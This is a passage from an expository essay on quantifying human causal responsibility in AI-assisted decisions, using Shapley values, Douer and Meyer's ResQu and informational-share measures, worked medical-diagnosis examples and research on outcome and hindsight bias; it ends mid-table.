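The result depends on what v measures. In one version, from Baier, Funke and Majumdar's *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, a group has the value 1 if its members could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as before, and 0 otherwise.

When one approval is enough to release a payment, the clerk and the AI could have stopped it only together, so whoever joins second adds 1. Each joins second in half of the orders and therefore gets 1/2. When both approvals are necessary, either could have stopped the payment alone, so whoever joins first adds 1, and each again gets 1/2. The shares add up to 1 in both cases, but because they are the same, they don't show whether the clerk could have stopped the payment alone.

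| Contributor | Degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1) | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk, if one approval is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clerk, if both approvals are necessary | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each winning voter at 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

Baier and colleagues say that their shares are for comparing the parties to one event, not for comparing different events.

Shapley shares can be unequal. Suppose a payment needs approval from the clerk and from at least one of two AIs, and all three approve. The clerk could have stopped it alone, while the AIs could have stopped it only together. The clerk adds the power to stop the payment in four of the six possible joining orders, all but the two in which she joins last, so her share is 2/3 and each AI's is 1/6.

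The shares also depend on how many parties the investigator counts. If a payment needs approval from the clerk and one AI, the clerk's share is 1/2. The investigator could instead count the AI as two components, one that reads the invoice and one that checks the bank account, either of which could have stopped the payment. The clerk's share would then fall to 1/3, although the event is the same. Her degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1 in both cases.

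### Outcomes that involve chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies Shapley values to cases where nobody could have been sure of preventing the harm. In their method, a group's value, v, is the probability of the harm if its members act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If the first car had braked, there is a 20% chance that it would have failed to stop. For the second car the chance is 60%. They crash only if neither stops. The values are:

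- v(both cars) = 1, because neither brakes.
- v(first car) = 0.6, because the second car brakes but may not stop.
- v(second car) = 0.2, because the first car brakes but may not stop.
- v(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both cars brake and both may fail to stop.

The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its braking was more likely to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 because the risk of a crash would have been 12% even if both cars had braked, and Mu and Najib assign that risk to nobody.

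The same numbers could apply to a missed cancer. Suppose a supplier fails to install an update, the AI marks a scan as clear, and the doctor signs the report without looking. The updated AI would have missed 20% of such tumours, and a careful doctor would have missed 60%, independently of the AI. The supplier's share is then 0.64 and the doctor's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the tumour would have gone unnoticed even if both had done their jobs.

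These shares are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Suppose an expert later establishes that no doctor could have seen this particular tumour. The doctor's chance of missing it rises from 60% to 100%, and the supplier's share rises to 0.8. The doctor's share falls to 0, even though she was just as careless, because her carelessness made no difference to whether the tumour was missed.

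### Which uses need shares that add up to 1

Shares have to add up to 1 when people are dividing something fixed, such as £100,000 that the supplier and the hospital must together pay a patient. Some juries assign percentages of fault for this purpose. Shapley values can supply such figures, but someone still has to decide who should bear the unavoidable risk, because the causal analysis can't show which choice is fairer. If the patient bears that risk, the supplier pays £64,000 and the hospital, on the doctor's behalf, pays £24,000. If the supplier and the hospital must cover the whole sum in the same proportions, they pay about £73,000 and £27,000.

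A hospital that wants to prevent the next missed cancer only needs to rank its safeguards by how many misses each would prevent. When neither safeguard is working, installing the update would prevent 80% of such misses, careful reading would prevent 40%, and doing both would prevent 88%. If the two cost the same, the update should come first. The separate figures add up to more than 88% because the two safeguards would catch some of the same tumours, but this doesn't affect the ranking. A designer choosing between two systems by how much causal responsibility each leaves to the human also needs only a ranking, and Douer and Meyer's information-based measures estimate that amount.

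Blame does not require shares. The supplier and the doctor can each be fully to blame for what they did, whatever the other did. Before disciplining the doctor for the late diagnosis, the hospital should establish that her failure to look contributed to it, how far she fell short of proper care, and whether she had an excuse. Calling her 24% responsible would not answer any of these questions.

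## How shared control reduces and hides the human contribution

A hospital investigating what a doctor contributed to a missed cancer will probably start with the report she signed. Her signature shows that she made the final decision, but not how much the AI had determined before she saw the scan.

### Where the machine can take over

The machine can take over from the person at any of Douer and Meyer's four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the action, and an investigator needs a different record for each stage.

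A machine that gathers the information can control what the person sees. Suppose the AI shows the doctor only an enlarged view of the area it marked, and the tumour is somewhere else. Her report would look the same as one based on the whole scan. To tell the difference, the hospital needs a record of what appeared on her screen and whether she opened the full image. Douer and Meyer describe a driver in fog who depends almost entirely on the car's sensors for information, even though the driver still has the authority to steer.

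At the analysis stage, the doctor may see the whole image but also the AI's conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI if it answers before they have formed their own view. Afterwards, the doctor may not know what she would have concluded alone. The best evidence of that is a reading she recorded before seeing the AI's answer.

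When the machine also proposes the action, the person's part may shrink to approving it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI's requests stop paying close attention to them. A tired doctor and a careful one who agreed each time could leave the same list of approvals. It helps to know how often the doctor refused, how long she took and how many other cases were waiting.

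Finally, a machine may carry out the action itself or override the person's choice. If the AI books biopsies automatically, the log should show what the doctor instructed, what the system did, and when each happened. Otherwise the doctor could be blamed for a cancellation she tried to reverse.

When someone has a task but lacks the power to do it, engineers call this a "responsibility-authority double bind." Douer and Meyer point out that a person with full authority can also have very little influence. A doctor, for example, may be free to reject any AI recommendation but have no information that would ever lead her to do so.

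### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures this influence by asking how well someone who knew everything on the machine's side could predict the final action. If they could predict it perfectly, the person added nothing of their own. The formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Z is the final action, and Y stands for all the machine's variables: the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, defined as

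H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. Entropy is 0 if the action is certain and 1 bit if there are two equally likely actions, as with a fair coin. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once we know Y. The score is therefore 1 if the machine's variables tell us nothing about the action, and 0 if they determine it completely.

Suppose an AI recommends a biopsy for half of all patients and no biopsy for the other half. The doctor departs from 10% of the recommendations of each kind. Half of the patients still have biopsies, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that she followed it, so the remaining uncertainty is

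H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47.

Her score is 0.47. If she departed from only 1% of the recommendations, it would be about 0.08.

She changed the decision for 10% of the patients, so her score of 0.47 is not the share of decisions she changed. The "outcome" in the formula is only the action, such as ordering a biopsy. Whether the patient has cancer or suffers any harm does not affect the score.

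### A forecast for designers

A designer can apply the formula before anyone has used the system by working out how a sensible person would behave. Douer and Meyer do this for a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume that the operator has some independent evidence, knows how reliable the machine is and combines that evidence optimally with the machine's classification.

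The forecast depends largely on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer call this ability sensitivity and measure it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the typical readings for the two kinds of object. The operator's score falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. An operator who is over three times as sensitive as the machine scores close to 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator scores about 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator already knows.

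The operator's causal responsibility also depends on how well the machine's settings match the operator's priorities. The designers may have set the machine to raise an alarm at the slightest suspicion, while the operator cares much more about avoiding false alarms. A sensible operator would then rely less on the machine, even if it is a good one. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, where the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility score is below 10% if the two thresholds are similar but reaches 40–50% if they are very different.

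The forecast is the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator has the same information and the same final choice in both cases. But this result depends on the model leaving out time. People who have to interrupt a machine may not notice the problem until it is too late, as the safety driver's case in Tempe showed.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) conclude that rules requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer expect organisations to comply by adding a person who relies mostly on the system's information and whose responsibility score will therefore be very low. To give that person real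 influence, legislators would have to require independent evidence as well as the power to refuse.

### An average over past decisions

A hospital with records of past decisions can apply the same formula to them, using observed frequencies instead of predicted probabilities. The result is the doctor's average contribution to those decisions.

Douer and Meyer warn that this works only for a period in which the person and the system behaved consistently. If the doctor trusted the AI until March and then began to ignore it, an average for the whole year would describe neither period. They suggest calculating the score separately for each stable period.

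The hospital also needs many decisions to calculate a reliable score, especially if departures are rare. Suppose a doctor reads 200 scans, with the recommendations split equally between two kinds, and departs from one of each kind. Her score is 0.08. Two more unusual patients, one of each kind, would have nearly doubled it to 0.14. The formula uses frequencies, so it cannot be applied to a single decision.

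### What the score leaves out

One problem that Douer and Meyer do not discuss is that the formula takes no account of whether the person was right to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI's recommendations are wrong 10% of the time. One doctor overrules it in exactly those cases, so all her decisions are right. Another overrules it for a random 10% of patients, which reduces the proportion of correct decisions from 90% to 82%. Both doctors score 0.47. A hospital that rewarded high scores would encourage doctors to disagree with the AI, whether or not they had a reason.

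Even a doctor who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. Nobody is likely to work this way, but the example shows that the formula measures unpredictability, which is only a rough guide to influence.

Because of the problem of two sufficient causes, the score can also be low for a doctor who never relies on the AI. A doctor who reads every scan without looking at the AI's answer, but happens to agree with it 99% of the time, scores 0.08, the same as one who nearly always defers to it. She would have written the same reports with the AI switched off, so her score doesn't mean that the AI made the other 92% of the contribution.

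Douer and Meyer discuss the person who could refuse but always agrees. They borrow an example of a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing each time a light comes on. Because the operator has no other information, Douer and Meyer call the operator's responsibility insignificant. The operator adds no judgement, but if the weapon can't fire until someone presses the button, every press is a but-for cause of what follows.

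ResQu measures something narrower than causal responsibility as lawyers and philosophers usually understand it. A score near 0 suggests that replacing the person with an automatic "yes" would have changed few of the recorded decisions. This can help a hospital decide whether a doctor's check is worth having. But it doesn't rule out the doctor's approval as a cause, or show that she would have approved anything. The AI may have made no obvious mistakes in the recorded cases, and she may have caught one if it had.

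### Two laboratory experiments

Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In their first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played a factory worker who had to accept good items and reject defective ones. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed how a classification system had judged the item. Participants earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

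Half the students had rectangles that were fairly easy to tell apart, while the others had a harder task. Every student used both an accurate system (right 87% of the time) and a weaker one (right 69% of the time). They made 100 decisions with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. Afterwards they rated how much they had contributed.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two systems of equally high sensitivity. One system used a threshold that suited the students' scoring rules. The other used such a cautious threshold that it flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the good ones.

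| Student's task | System | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Harder | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured scores, and 0.94 between measured scores and how much students felt they had contributed. Both correlations are based on the averages for six conditions, not on individual students. A correlation can also be high when the predictions are badly wrong, as long as they rise and fall with the results. In both experiments, students who had the harder task and the accurate system scored more than three times what the model predicted.

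Douer and Meyer attribute this to poor performers overestimating their own ability. These students should have let the system decide nearly everything, but they kept overruling it. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system's alone was 2.3, so their extra responsibility consisted largely of making the results worse. They would have done better to follow the red and green squares and ignore the rectangles.

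The students' sense of their own contribution was accurate on average, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. The journal version, *Theoretical, measured, and subjective responsibility in aided decision making* (Douer and Meyer, 2021), adds that the students' beliefs about their own abilities and the system's also influenced how they used it. If doctors are similar, a doctor's statement that she "mostly relied on the AI" may reflect her opinion of the AI more than her decisions. She would probably judge her contribution less accurately than the students did, because they learned immediately whether each answer was right, while she might not hear about a missed cancer for months.

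### The dairy control room

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor shows that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and shows a tank as empty when it still contains milk. If the operator believes the alert and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

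The operator can climb up and look inside the tank, but this delays production by 15 minutes and costs the dairy about 750 shekels. Ruining a tank's milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, but the dairy has nearly 3,900 true alerts for each false one. Operators estimated that their own guesses about whether a tank was empty were right 90% of the time. Even if an operator thinks a tank still has milk in it, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being correct. Following the alert then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with almost 750 for checking. The best policy is therefore always to press the button, which gives the operator a ResQu score of 0.

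Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the dairy: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. In the first, an operator followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The interviewed operator thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility for the loss, but the supervisor held them fully responsible, and the other three gave similar answers. In the second, the loss was only 400 litres and the alert had seemed more plausible, and the supervisor and the two managers were more lenient. In the third, the operator doubted a true alert and went to check. The quality manager approved because she preferred a small delay to the risk of a major error.

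Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. They suggest that people hold others more responsible than they would hold themselves, and say their laboratory study found the same tendency. However, Douer and Meyer report in that study that students rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

Douer and colleagues worry that managers will unfairly blame operators who were right to trust the alert. That concern is reasonable, but the score of 0 doesn't show that the managers were wrong about causation. Pressing the button was a but-for cause of the loss, even if the operator had an excellent excuse. The score also depends on which options the model includes. The supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called to ask about the tank, which the supervisor had filled only half an hour earlier. The model doesn't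 include that option, though a call might have taken almost no effort.

### When the machine helps to set the goal

An alert about a milk tank has two possible values, so it is easy to count how often the operator follows it. A language model can produce a report, a plan or a computer program, and there may be no single recommendation to compare with the result. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, adapt information theory to text. They calculate how improbable the finished text would be if the model had no instructions, and how much less improbable it becomes once the model has the person's input. The human contribution is

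[I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y),

where y is the text, x is the person's input, and I is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. If the text carries 1,000 bits of information without the input and 600 with it, the person contributed 40%.

As expected, scores were highest when a model polished a text the person had supplied, lower when it worked from a summary, and lower still when it had only a title. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and their judgements matched the scores about 96% of the time.

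The measure credits everything in the person's input to the person, even if they got the idea from the AI earlier in the conversation. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CoTrace, a tool that analyses the whole conversation. It breaks the goal of the work into small, checkable requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. A language model then traces who introduced or changed each requirement and which earlier messages influenced it.

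Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11–26% of shaping the goals and 96–99% of carrying them out. People mostly decided what they wanted overall, but the AI's share of goal-shaping rose as the goals became more specific, and it supplied many of the details. The logs include models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the proportions may have changed since.

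These details can matter a lot. Suppose the doctor asks a language model to write up a scan as "nothing urgent", and the model adds that the patient should return in twelve months. She signs the report, and the cancer spreads before the appointment. She decided to report the scan as not urgent, but the model chose the twelve-month interval. A reader could learn this from her conversation with the model, but not from the finished report.

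A vague request leaves more for the AI to decide. In simulations with a language model playing the user, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user was encouraged to be vague. The AI can also influence requirements that the person states. In a small sample of such cases, the most common pattern was for the AI to produce a draft and the person to respond by asking for something new.

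AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision, make the person's contribution harder to trace. In the data that Kim and colleagues examined, agents introduced a smaller share of the requirements than chatbots did (6% against 47% in data analysis, for example). People didn't necessarily have more control over the agents, because an agent that works silently may make similar choices without stating them as requirements. In further simulations, the assistant's share rose from 25% to 43% when it had to send a message before each use of a tool.

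Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more plans, tool calls and intermediate results than the people supervising them can review. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A programmer who relies on plans and tests in this way may approve every step without knowing which decisions they have approved.

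People can also misjudge how much they contribute in an ordinary chat with a language model. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan trips with one and then look at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Participants' ratings of how much of the work they had carried out then fell by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. Some of the change in ratings may have come from anchoring on CoTrace's scores, which Kim and colleagues stress are estimates of contribution, not measures of responsibility.

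Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants also reviewed logs of how students had used AI for an assignment. With CoTrace, they identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student 0 for the assignment while the other left the original mark of 100 unchanged.

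## Measuring the human part in a single past decision

An investigator looking into a missed cancer has to judge the doctor's decision about one patient. Douer and Meyer propose two measures for a single past decision like this. The informational share estimates how much of the evidence came from the person's own observation. Reasonability scores how close the person's choice came to the best one available.

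### Why an average cannot settle one event

Douer and Meyer's average score depends on how much a person's actions vary over many decisions, so it doesn't measure the doctor's part in the single decision to clear this patient. Xie and colleagues can score a single text because a language model supplies the probabilities they need, but nobody has such probabilities for a doctor's decision.

Even an accurate average is based mostly on other patients, so it can misrepresent a doctor's part in a single decision. A doctor who follows the AI 99 times in 100 will have a low average score, but the missed cancer may be the hundredth case, in which she overruled the AI on strong evidence of her own. An average for a whole department is even less reliable, because doctors differ in how often they follow the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed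 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to flag blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second. After five years, some still rejected half of them while others accepted nearly all.

### The informational share

The informational share compares three beliefs about the patient: what an ideal reasoner would believe from the AI's output alone, from the doctor's own observation alone, and from both together. All three also take account of how common cancer is among such patients. If the combined belief is far from the AI-only belief, the doctor's observation must have moved it. The formula is

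share = D(both, AI) / [D(both, AI) + D(both, own)],

where D is the distance between two beliefs. The doctor's share is 0 if her observation adds nothing to the AI's output, and 1 if the AI's output adds nothing to her observation. If each source would justify the same belief on its own, and the two together justify a stronger one, her share is 0.5.

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each belief with the average of the two. For beliefs P and Q with average M,

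D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)].

The sums cover the patient's possible states, here cancer and no cancer. The distance is 0 if the beliefs are identical and 1 if no state has a probability above zero in both.

A ratio can make a trivial difference look important. If the two distances were 0.02 and 0.01, the doctor's share would be 67%, although either source alone would have led to almost the same belief. Douer and Meyer therefore recommend reporting the distances along with the share.

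### Reasonability

The second measure starts from the combined belief and asks what the person should have done. Each option has an expected utility, U, which is the value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The score is

reasonability = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best).

The best option always scores 1. Douer and Meyer use exponentials because they don't think a tiny advantage should make one option right and the other wrong. In one of their examples, two options were almost equally good, and the slightly worse one scored 0.78.

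### The doctor's case in numbers

Douer and Meyer illustrate both measures with an unnamed alert system. The same numbers can describe the doctor's case.

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have cancer. The AI has a detection sensitivity of 2.0 and the doctor 1.5, so the AI is usually more accurate. It flags 69% of cancers and 7% of healthy patients, and it flags this scan. The doctor's impression of the scan is −1.5, on a scale where healthy scans average 0 and scans showing cancer average 1.5, so the scan looks unusually clean to her, even for a healthy patient. She clears the patient, who turns out to have cancer.

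An ideal reasoner would update the 20% using Bayes' law. From the flag alone, the chance of cancer is

(0.2 × 0.69) / (0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.07) ≈ 72%.

For the doctor's impression, the flag rates give way to the likelihood of a reading of −1.5, which is 0.004 if the patient has cancer and 0.13 if not. Combining the two sources means multiplying by both sets of numbers. (The results below come from unrounded inputs, so they differ slightly from what the rounded ones give.)

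| Evidence | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| None, beyond the type of patient | 20% |
| The AI's flag alone | 72% |
| The doctor's impression alone | 1% |
| Both | 8% |

The distance from the combined belief to the AI-only belief is 0.58, and to the doctor-only belief it is 0.16. Her informational share is

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79%.

She supplied most of the evidence although the AI is the better detector, because this scan looked so unlike a cancer to her.

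For reasonability, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision of either kind, −10 to a false alarm (here a needless biopsy) and −20 to a miss. One line of their paper prints the last figure without its minus sign, but their calculations use −20. The expected values are

clearing the patient: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

ordering a biopsy: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4.

Clearing the patient was the better option, so it scores 1. A biopsy scores e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth.

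If a biopsy would have found the tumour, the doctor's decision was a but-for cause of the late diagnosis. She also supplied most of the evidence behind the decision. She still made the best choice open to her, although a manager who knew only the first two facts might hold them against her. About one in twelve patients with this flag and this impression has cancer, so a doctor who always made the best choice would still miss some cancers.

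### When the doctor does not reason ideally

The informational share shows how much weight the doctor's evidence deserved, not how much she gave it. Douer and Meyer say that the measure assumes optimal reasoning, and they offer it as a benchmark because investigators can usually see what people did but not what they believed.

The gap matters most when someone reasons badly. Suppose the doctor dismissed the flag and cleared the patient without opening the scan. She had no observation of her own, so the best available belief was the AI's 72%. Her choice then scores about one ten-millionth for reasonability, which seems right. But her informational share is 0, which could suggest that the AI made the decision for her, even though she went against the only evidence she had. Douer and Meyer don't discuss this case, but their formula gives that result.

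Careful radiologists depart from the ideal too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own reading. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) estimates that people give an AI less weight the more confident they are in their first assessment. So the doctor's actual belief could have been well below 8%, and her own impression could have accounted for nearly all of that belief.

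Douer and Meyer's example assumes that the person and the machine observe uncorrelated properties, which is similar to the radiologists' mistaken assumption. This may be reasonable when a doctor examines the patient while the AI reads the scan, but not when both read the same image. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who ignore this overlap in evidence. Such people count the shared evidence twice, and a weak AI can then make their decisions worse.

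When the doctor and the AI disagree, overlap between their readings can make the AI's flag more important. If their readings had a correlation of 0.5 both among patients with cancer and among those without, the same flag and the same impression would imply about an 18% chance of cancer instead of 8%, and the doctor's informational share would fall from 79% to about 63%. An AI whose readings usually match hers would seldom flag such a clean-looking scan unless cancer was present. These figures extend Douer and Meyer's example and do not appear in their paper. They show that an investigator needs to know how much the two sources overlap.

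The doctor's causal responsibility also depends on their ability on the day. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to decisions that unfold over time. They warn of a "Responsibility Cliff" because the human's causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in detection ability caused by fatigue or other factors.

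Reasonability can drop just as sharply. If a fever had reduced the doctor's sensitivity from 1.5 to 0.6, her impression of −1.5 would be much weaker evidence, the combined chance of cancer would be about 46%, and clearing the patient would score only 0.04. This score is fair only if she knew how much the fever had impaired her judgement, because the calculation assumes she did.

### How the payoffs determine the score

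Reasonability depends on the units of the payoffs. If we divide every payoff in the example by ten, the gap between the two options shrinks from 16 to 1.6, and the score for a biopsy rises from almost 0 to e^(−1.6), or 0.20, even though the patient and the evidence are the same. Recording costs in thousands of pounds instead of pounds would have a similar effect.

The best option scores 1 in any units, but changing the units can make a bad choice look nearly acceptable. Douer and Meyer's scores are almost always close to 0 or 1. They attribute this to the exponential formula, but it also depends on the size of their payoffs, since payoffs expressed in smaller numbers would have produced many more scores in between. An investigator would do better to report the difference in expected value, in units that mean something to the people involved.

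The relative size of the payoffs matters more. In the example, missing a cancer scores 30 points lower than catching it, and a needless biopsy scores 20 points lower than correctly clearing the patient. A miss is then one and a half times as bad as a needless biopsy, so a biopsy is the better choice only if the chance of cancer is above 40%. Few patients would accept that threshold. If the chance is 8%, a biopsy becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about 11.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the doctor's score could then fall from 1 to nearly 0 on the same evidence.

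So whether we find that she chose reasonably depends heavily on how bad we judge a missed cancer to be. Douer and Meyer use the payoffs that the person assigns to each result. This makes sense for predicting behaviour, but a doctor who cared little about missed cancers could score 1 for clearing almost everyone. For an inquiry, the values should come from hospital guidelines written before anyone knew about this patient.

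### What the two measures leave out

Reasonability assesses a choice, not whether the choice caused the outcome. The doctor's decision scores 1 regardless of whether the patient had cancer or whether a biopsy would have found it. The informational share doesn't establish causation either, because it concerns the evidence behind a decision rather than the decision's effects. An investigator still has to apply the but-for or NESS test.

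Both measures also take the doctor's observation as given. Suppose she formed her impression of −1.5 from a twenty-second glance at the scan, but a careful look would have given her 1.5. Together with the flag, that would have put the chance of cancer at 89%. Her decision still scores 1, because it was the best response to what she had seen. Her mistake was looking so briefly, and the investigator would have to score that as a separate decision, taking into account how many other scans were waiting.

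The supplier and the hospital do not appear in the calculation. It treats the AI's sensitivity and its threshold for raising a flag as fixed, although somebody chose them. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that Douer and Meyer's information-theoretic approach divides responsibility only between the human and the automation. The remaining 21% in the doctor's case is not the supplier's share of the blame, because a supplier that had skipped its testing could have sold the hospital a system just as sensitive as one from a supplier that had done everything possible.

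Douer and Meyer give the human a score of zero when a machine acts alone, as in automatic braking, but this score doesn't account for the decision to let it act alone. Suppose a manager switches on a setting that lets the AI clear patients without a doctor, and the AI clears someone with cancer. If a doctor would have caught the cancer, the manager's decision is a but-for cause of the miss. The investigator should therefore find out who switched the setting on and what they knew about the AI's error rate.

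Douer and Meyer suggest applying their measures to the ignored warning at UBS but give no figures for it. More recent work has mostly developed alternatives to these measures. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider systems in which an AI decides when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. After a bad outcome, they ask whether a person deciding alone would have made the same mistake. If not, they attribute responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on. If so, they attribute it to the person who received the case, or to the AI and the designer if the AI never passed it on.

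This includes the designer, but the rules are crude. A person who receives a case and gets it wrong is responsible regardless of how good their evidence was. The AI and the designer are responsible for failing to pass on a case even if the person would also have got it wrong. Qi and colleagues accept that this may seem counterintuitive, since passing the case on would not have prevented the error, but they argue that an AI should always consider asking for help. That is a reasonable standard for designers, but it sets out a duty rather than identifying a causal contribution.

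*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a piece of information by how much it could improve an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff. In a simplified version of the calculation, the doctor's impression was worth 16 points, because it changed the best choice from a biopsy (−8.4) to clearing the patient (7.6). The flag was worth nothing once she had looked at the scan, because clearing the patient was the best choice with or without it. The informational share still gives the AI 21%, because the flag raised the chance of cancer from 1% to 8%. An investigator can use the share to find out what shaped the belief, and Guo and colleagues' approach to find out what could have changed a sensible decision. That approach depends on the payoffs and assumes ideal reasoning.

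### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

An investigator who knows that the patient had cancer may judge the doctor's decision more harshly than it deserves. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. The students knew the risks in advance, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from the result. The participants who were asked said they shouldn't take outcomes into account, but they did. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found this bias.

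Hindsight bias is a different mistake, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, found both biases among 191 Dutch physicians. All the physicians read the same description of a patient with abdominal pain, but what they read about the outcome varied. Of those who read that the patient did well, 88% rated the care as adequate, compared with 84% of those who learned no outcome and 44% of those who read that the outcome was bad. Physicians who knew of the bad outcome put the chance of it at 32%, while those who learned no outcome put it at 15%. Neither bias appeared in a headache case where the care had been excellent.

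Reasonability protects against outcome bias because its formula leaves out the outcome, but it is still open to hindsight bias because the person estimating the probabilities may know what happened. If hindsight roughly doubled an investigator's estimate for the doctor's patient, as in the abdominal pain case, the estimate would rise from 8% to about 17%. That would not change the verdict if a biopsy is worthwhile only above 40%, but it would reverse it if the threshold is 10%.

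Judgments about missed tumours are especially prone to hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied radiology malpractice suits, on how hard it is to defend a radiologist once someone has pointed out the abnormality and even jurors can see it. One remedy is to mix the scan with others and show it to several radiologists who don't know the outcome. If few of them notice anything, the scan probably looked normal to the original radiologist too.

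An outcome can still be legitimate evidence because, as Baron and Hershey note, it may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. A doctor who has missed a cancer has a motive to say that the scan looked clean. In the worked example, only about 0.1% of scans with cancer would look as clean to her as this one did, compared with about 7% of healthy scans. If her word is all the investigator has, the patient's cancer is a reason to doubt it. A note she made at the time would be much better evidence.

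### The records an investigator would need

*Beyond Individual Fault*, a framework for judging liability in obstetrics, requires assessors to reconstruct the information, uncertainty and reasonable alternatives at the time of the decision, and only then to consider whether the professional fell short. In the doctor's case, this reconstruction would require at least the following records.

| What the investigator needs to establish | Where to look |
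|---|---|
| How common cancer is among similar patients | Referral notes and the hospital's past results |
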